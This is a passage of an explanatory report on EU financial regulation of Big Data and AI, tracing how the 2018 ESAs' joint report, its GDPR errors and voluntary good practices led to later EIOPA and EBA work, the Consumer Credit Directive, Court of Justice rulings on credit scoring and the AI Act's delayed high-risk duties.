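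The most important difference concerns Article 22. According to paragraph 117, consumers can ask for human intervention in profiling, express their view and contest a decision based on profiling. Under Article 22, these three rights apply only to decisions based *solely* on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. People have a right not to be subject to such a decision unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When a firm relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person exercise the three rights.

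A bank may therefore let software decide loan applications if this is necessary for the contract, as long as rejected applicants can have a person review their case. If an employee makes the decision and only consults a credit score, the applicant does not have these rights. Courts later had to decide how to distinguish the two situations. The ESAs also left out Article 22(4), which bars firms from basing such decisions on health data and other sensitive data without explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

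Several of the ESAs' references also point to the wrong provision:

| Subject | Reference in the final report | Provision in the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of data | Article 5(1)(c) | Article 5(1)(d) |
| Explicit consent to automated decisions | Article 22(c) | Article 22(2)(c) |
| Correction of data | Article 15 | Article 16 |
| Objection to processing | Article 15 | Article 21 |
| Advance notice of automated decisions | Article 15 | Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g) |

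The report's description of Article 22 makes existing law look more protective than it was, which affects the ESAs' conclusion. The report also gives wrong article numbers, but these do not affect the conclusion.

### The nine good practices

The Joint Committee of the ESAs also suggested nine good practices for firms, labelled a to i:

- **Processes and algorithms:** regularly monitor Big Data tools and methods as technology and risks change (a).
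- **Consumer protection:** regularly check that products based on Big Data serve consumers' interests (b); have procedures for putting things right, for instance when finer segmentation affects prices or access (c); take the risks of Big Data into account when handling complaints (d); follow industry codes of conduct under the GDPR (e); take particular care with social media data, which may be inaccurate and which people may not realise is public (f); and balance automated decisions with human intervention (g).
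- **Disclosure:** be open with customers about the use of Big Data to process their data (h), and help to educate the public about it (i).

Item c comes closest to addressing the main risks identified in the discussion paper, but it lets firms decide what counts as harm and how to remedy it. Item g does not specify which decisions need human involvement.

In paragraph 51, the ESAs wrote that supervisors and firms should become able to test Big Data methods "in order to prevent biases and flaws". None of the nine items includes such testing. A lender could follow item a by monitoring how well its model predicts defaults, without comparing its refusals across ethnic groups.

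The list does not include making models explainable either. Under item h, a bank could tell customers exactly which data it used while relying on a model its own staff could not explain. It also does not include testing tools before launch, naming someone responsible for them or telling customers when a price depends on their willingness to pay.

The practices were voluntary. The ESAs could have issued guidelines, but they offered an "indicative" list instead.

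### What the ESAs promised and left unanswered

The ESAs pledged to keep monitoring the use of Big Data, assess whether existing rules worked, and take further action "if and when required". They would also stay in regular contact with data protection authorities and support any guidance those authorities gave to the market.

The ESAs promised less on specific risks. Each authority would assess whether there was a need to monitor how fine segmentation affected access to financial products. The lack of evidence was least reassuring on pricing, but there too the authorities committed only to assess whether it was worth monitoring how firms set their prices and which data they used. Some respondents had warned that Big Data techniques could set off spirals in asset prices, and the ESAs would assess whether they needed to consider Big Data's role in systemic risk.

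The ESAs also never directly answered question 14 of the discussion paper, on prohibitions. They recorded that some respondents wanted a broader discussion of what data a firm should be allowed to use, and that some wanted regulation of discrimination and inappropriate price optimisation. But they took no position on either in their replies.

Calling legislation premature is only a partial answer, because some prohibitions would not have needed a new law. A footnote to the 2016 paper suggested that the ESAs' new powers to intervene against investment products might become relevant if flawed tools harmed many consumers at once. The final report does not mention this possibility. Those powers would not have covered car insurance or loans, where much of the concern about pricing lay, but they could have applied to some of the investment products the ESAs had discussed.

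### Artificial intelligence

The final report treats AI mainly as an extension of Big Data. Most respondents saw it as "an additional layer of Big Data analytics", useful for finding patterns, classifying data and making predictions (paragraph 99). A few, including technology providers, expected it to bring considerable change because it could analyse large amounts of unstructured data. Others, especially in the securities sector, thought AI was not yet mature enough for anyone to predict its development.

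Respondents were mostly concerned about opacity. Some, including consumer representatives, expected machine learning to make it harder for firms to explain their decisions and for customers to compare offers (paragraph 39). A few thought AI could generally intensify the risks described in the discussion paper (paragraph 50). Some also warned that supervisors and firms might struggle to understand the tools.

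The ESAs responded to the comments in paragraph 50 by agreeing that the issues deserved closer monitoring and that testing was important. They did not respond to the separate section on AI, and their conclusions do not mention it. Because existing rules were technology-neutral, they would also apply to AI, but a supervisor cannot easily apply a duty of fairness to a decision that nobody can explain.

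### The factsheet and early reactions

The ESAs published a consumer factsheet, *Use of Big Data by financial institutions*, alongside the report. It advises people to control what they share, check their privacy settings and consent only if they are comfortable with the provider. Anyone with a problem can complain to the firm, and then to a national complaints body or data protection authority. The factsheet also repeats the misleading account of consent by telling consumers that processing their data "mostly requires" it.

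Early press coverage largely followed the ESAs' own summary. MLex's *Big Data benefits outweigh risks, EU financial agencies say* (2018) appeared the same day, and Finadium's *More big data regulation “premature” despite risks, say European authorities* repeated the report's aims from the press release.

*Is Big Data harmful to our financial well-being?* (2018), a June post on the consumer law blog Recent Developments in European Consumer Law, was more critical. It discussed the factsheet's example of a health care worker who has difficulty getting a loan because a lender misreads their movements on night shifts as a sign of an unhealthy lifestyle. The post pointed out that the worker might never learn the reason. Even if they did, they might not know how many times they had agreed to share their location, or where to turn the settings off.

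The worker's legal position was also weaker than the factsheet implied. If the loan was a mortgage, EU law would at least require the lender to tell the worker if the refusal was based on automated processing. The GDPR gives people the right to correct inaccurate data, but the location data was accurate and the lender had drawn the wrong inference from it. The worker could contest that inference under Article 22 if software alone had refused the loan, but not if an employee had made the decision after reading the software's assessment.

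## What later EU work on AI in finance kept and changed

### EIOPA's search for evidence

In the summer of 2018, EIOPA acted on the ESAs' promise to keep monitoring Big Data by starting a review of how firms used it in motor and health insurance. This is the clearest case of the final report leading to further work. EIOPA cited the report in its questionnaire to firms and described the review as a follow-up in its factsheet on the results, *Big Data Analytics in Motor and Health Insurance* (2019).

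The review covered the market much more fully than the consultation had. In total, 222 insurers and intermediaries in 28 jurisdictions responded, and the insurers collected about 60% of motor and health premiums in their national markets. National supervisors and two consumer associations also contributed. EIOPA found that 31% of the firms already used tools such as AI and machine learning, mainly for pricing, underwriting and claims, and another 24% were testing them.

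EIOPA listed price optimisation among the uses of Big Data in pricing, along with "churn models" that predict which customers are about to leave. It also noted that some rating factors seemed to stand in for a customer's wealth or price sensitivity. EIOPA thus confirmed that price optimisation existed in Europe, but did not establish how many people paid more because of it.

EIOPA had no evidence "as yet" that finer risk assessment was excluding high-risk customers, although firms expected Big Data to have more impact in the coming years. This is somewhat more reassuring than the 2017 consultation, because EIOPA had asked a large part of the market detailed questions. But EIOPA still relied mostly on what insurers reported, and an insurer that turns someone away does not usually learn whether that person found cover elsewhere.

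Insurance Europe, the federation of national insurance associations, treated the result as settling the matter. It argued that the risks had not materialised and that existing protections were sufficient, according to Sheehan (2019) in *Insurance Europe endorses EU verdict on benefits of big data*. EIOPA itself thought that some risks needed further work, particularly the fairness of Big Data and the difficulty of explaining what AI tools do. BEUC (2020) still had "serious concerns" about harm to consumers.

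### Filling the gaps in the good practices

The nine good practices of 2018 did not include testing for bias, using explainable models or assigning responsibility for a tool. The European Banking Authority covered much of this in its *Report on Big Data and Advanced Analytics* of January 2020. That report came from the EBA's own programme on financial technology, and the EBA had published the programme's roadmap on the same day as the ESAs' final report. The 2020 report is therefore better seen as parallel work than as a result of the joint project.

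The EBA described what a bank needs to use these methods well, from data management to governance, and added a set of "elements of trust". A bank should be able to explain how a model reaches a result, or at least the grounds for it. It should also check that the model does not treat groups unfairly, and keep enough records for an auditor to reconstruct each step. The other elements were ethics, data protection, data quality, security and consumer protection.

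The 2020 report imposed no duties, but the EBA soon included some of its ideas in its guidelines on loan origination, published that May. The EBA told banks that assess borrowers with automated models to have procedures for detecting and preventing bias, and to understand the models' assumptions and limitations. Unlike the ESAs' voluntary list of 2018, guidelines carry a comply-or-explain duty.

In insurance, EIOPA next set up a group of outside experts, the Consultative Expert Group on Digital Ethics, in September 2019 to follow up its 2019 review of motor and health insurance (EIOPA, 2021). The final report's influence on this work was indirect. The group's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Principles* (2021) lists the 2019 review in its references but not the 2018 report.

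The group proposed six principles: proportionality, fairness, transparency, human oversight, data governance and robustness. Under proportionality, an insurer assesses the possible impact of each use of AI and decides which safeguards that use needs. A pricing model for health insurance would need more safeguards than a tool that sorts invoices. This gave firms a way to decide how much human involvement a decision required, a question the ESAs had left open.

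On several other points, EIOPA's Consultative Expert Group on Digital Ethics was more specific than the ESAs had been. It said insurers should give named staff documented responsibilities, try to detect and reduce bias, and tell customers the main factors behind their premium. When choosing rating factors, they should remember that a factor can correlate with claims without causing them. The group also said insurers should avoid pricing that aims to extract the most a customer will pay and claims handling that aims for the least a claimant will accept, two practices on which the ESAs had taken no position in 2018.

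The principles were not binding and did not necessarily represent EIOPA's views. The group's members supported the framework as a whole without agreeing to every statement in it. Some doubted that ethical commitments by firms could solve problems of market structure and competition. The group recognised that insurers cannot always offer affordable cover, for example in places heavily exposed to floods, and left such cases to politics.

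### Price optimisation

The evidence on pricing changed more than the evidence on exclusion. In a survey for EIOPA's 2021 report on consumer trends, 59% of national supervisors saw evidence of price optimisation in their motor insurance markets and 29% saw it in household insurance, according to Intelligent Insurer. EIOPA reported that the main consequence was higher premiums for loyal and vulnerable customers, and that supervisors also saw some unlawful indirect discrimination. The percentages show that "limited evidence" no longer described the situation, but because they count supervisors, they do not show how many insurers used price optimisation or how much it cost customers.

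On 16 March 2023, five years after the final report, EIOPA (2023) announced that it wanted to eliminate pricing strategies that treat customers unfairly. Its *Supervisory statement on differential pricing practices in non-life insurance lines of business* (2023) gives the details, and a footnote there lists the ESAs' joint report first among EIOPA's earlier work on the subject. EIOPA also replaced the term "price optimisation" with "differential pricing", because "optimisation" suggests an improvement.

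The statement is aimed mainly at "price walking", in which an insurer repeatedly raises a customer's premium at renewal for reasons unrelated to risk or cost. EIOPA considered that this already breached the legal duty to treat customers fairly and the rules on product governance. It reasoned that price is a feature of the product, and that repeated increases of this kind do not match the needs of any target market.

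Suppose Ben, the loyal customer in the earlier example, first pays €380, and his insurer then raises the premium by 5% at each renewal because it expects him to stay. After three renewals he pays about €440, although his risk has not changed. EIOPA would treat that as unlawful. If the insurer instead quotes him €440 from the start because he seems unlikely to compare offers, there is no repeated increase, and EIOPA did not declare this practice unlawful outright. The insurer must still be able to show that its pricing does not treat customers unfairly.

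BEUC had wanted regulators to ban any input that leads to price optimisation. EIOPA instead restricted one way of using such inputs and still let insurers offer discounts to people who shop around. The UK already had a stricter and simpler rule. Since January 2022, insurers there have not been allowed to quote a renewing motor or home customer more than they would charge an equivalent new one.

EIOPA reached its view without new legislation, which supports the ESAs' argument that general duties can cover new practices. The ESAs had cited the duty of fairness in 2018, though the insurance directive that contains it only began to apply that October. Evidence had been missing, along with a willingness to say what the duty meant. The statement is weaker than a law because it covers only non-life insurance and sets expectations for national supervisors under EIOPA's task of making supervision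 consistent, with no formal obligation to comply or explain.

### Social media data in credit assessments

In 2018 the ESAs only advised firms to take particular care with social media data. Article 18 of the new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, bars lenders from using social networks as a source when they assess whether a consumer can repay a loan. It also bars them from using sensitive data such as health information. Lenders must base the assessment on the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances.

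For loans, this ban gives BEUC much of what it asked for in 2017. It is unclear whether the ESAs' project contributed. The directive does not cite the final report, and consumer groups could make the same case directly to the Parliament and the Council, which had the power to legislate. The ban is also narrow, because the directive does not cover mortgages or insurance. A motor insurer that wants to read its customers' social media posts still has only the GDPR and general insurance law to consider.

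The directive also gives more protection to someone like the health care worker in the ESAs' factsheet, whose lender mistook night shifts for an unhealthy lifestyle. The lender would struggle to justify using data on the worker's movements at night, which reveal little about their finances. If a credit assessment involves automated processing, the applicant can also ask for human intervention, an explanation, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. These rights apply even if an employee made the final decision, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

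For ordinary consumer loans, the law is now much closer to the ESAs' summary of the GDPR, which overstated the protections the GDPR gave. The directive also requires lenders to act honestly, fairly, transparently and professionally, which fills a gap in the rules the ESAs relied on. Lenders must tell consumers when a personalised offer is based on automated processing, but they need not say whether the offer reflects the consumer's willingness to pay.

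Member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026, so by early December lenders and supervisors had only about two weeks' experience with them.

### Credit scores in court

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice strengthened the GDPR's protections without changing its text. The first concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and how it had calculated her score. The agency gave her the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the details. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

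In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender making the decision cannot explain the score, and the agency that can explain it could claim that it made no decision.

This narrows the gap left by the word "solely". An agency cannot avoid Article 22 merely because a bank employee reads the score before refusing the loan. Courts still have to judge how strongly the bank relied on the score, which is harder when the employee also weighed payslips and savings than when the bank nearly always refuses applicants with low scores.

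*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned what a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the company might meet the requirement by telling her how different data would have changed the result, for instance that she would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill. If the company claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

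The ruling addresses part of the complaint that Big Data leaves people unable to challenge decisions, but not Castro and Wallace's objection that discrimination against a group can be detected only by comparing outcomes for many applicants.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires that kind of work for some financial products. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, three years after the ESAs called legislation premature. The Act classes AI used to assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except when it is used to detect financial fraud. During the negotiations, lawmakers extended the high-risk category to AI that assesses risk and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

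Developers must manage the risks of such systems throughout their use, check training data for possible bias, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Banks and insurers must also assess how a system could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. These requirements are compulsory, and much of what they cover was missing from the 2018 good practices.

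The AI Act also departs from the ESAs' reliance on technology neutrality. A lender takes on extra duties because it uses AI, even if a loan officer with a paper checklist would have reached the same decision. On its *AI Act* page, the European Commission justifies this by saying that it is difficult to find out why an AI system made a decision, and therefore whether the decision put someone at an unfair disadvantage. The Commission calls existing legislation "insufficient" for such problems. Respondents had warned the ESAs in 2017 about the same opacity.

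Still, the AI Act is a law for the whole economy, and it does not cite the final report. It reverses the ESAs' judgement for certain products, but that does not show the judgement was wrong in 2018, before the GDPR applied. The Act also leaves out much of what worried the ESAs. Motor and home insurance, where most of the evidence of price optimisation comes from, are not on its high-risk list, and it does not limit how much a firm may charge a customer who is unlikely to leave.

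### The position in December 2026

The three authorities have since explained how their existing rules apply to AI, mostly without asking for new ones. In May 2024, ESMA reminded investment firms that they must act in clients' best interests whatever tools they use, and that their management remains responsible for decisions made with AI. The reminder also covered general chatbots that employees use on their own initiative, possibly without the firm's knowledge.

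EIOPA's *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025) did the same for insurance. It covers AI systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, such as those that price car insurance. EIOPA expects insurers to keep records, provide human oversight, and attend to fairness and explainability, all in proportion to the risk. These expectations closely follow the principles that the outside expert group offered as advice in 2021.

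The EBA compared the AI Act with EU banking and payments law, concentrating on credit scoring. In November 2025 it reported that it had found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines, although banks would need to do some work to combine the two sets of rules. This finding about compatibility is narrower than the ESAs' 2018 finding, which addressed whether existing rules were enough.

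Protection now depends heavily on the product:

| Use of AI | High-risk under the AI Act | Other main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring applicants for consumer loans | Yes | Consumer Credit Directive; GDPR as interpreted in the two rulings |
| Pricing life and health insurance | Yes | GDPR; general insurance law |
| Pricing motor and home insurance | No | EIOPA's 2023 statement and 2025 opinion |
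| Advising retail investors | No | MiFID II, as explained by ESMA |
| Detecting financial fraud | No | GDPR; general financial law |

The high-risk duties in the first two rows do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year and postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). One reason was that the technical standards were late. A firm that follows these standards can presume that it complies with the Act, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

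Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the extra time. Banks still had to tell customers from August 2026 when they were dealing with a chatbot. Raposo (2026), who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and that the EU had only gained time.

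The delay matters most for life and health insurance, because borrowers can already rely on the Consumer Credit Directive and the court rulings. The Act, as adopted in 2024, also exempted high-risk systems on the market before the duties began, unless their design later changed significantly. A lender or insurer could therefore avoid the new duties for some time after December 2027 by keeping an old model largely unchanged.
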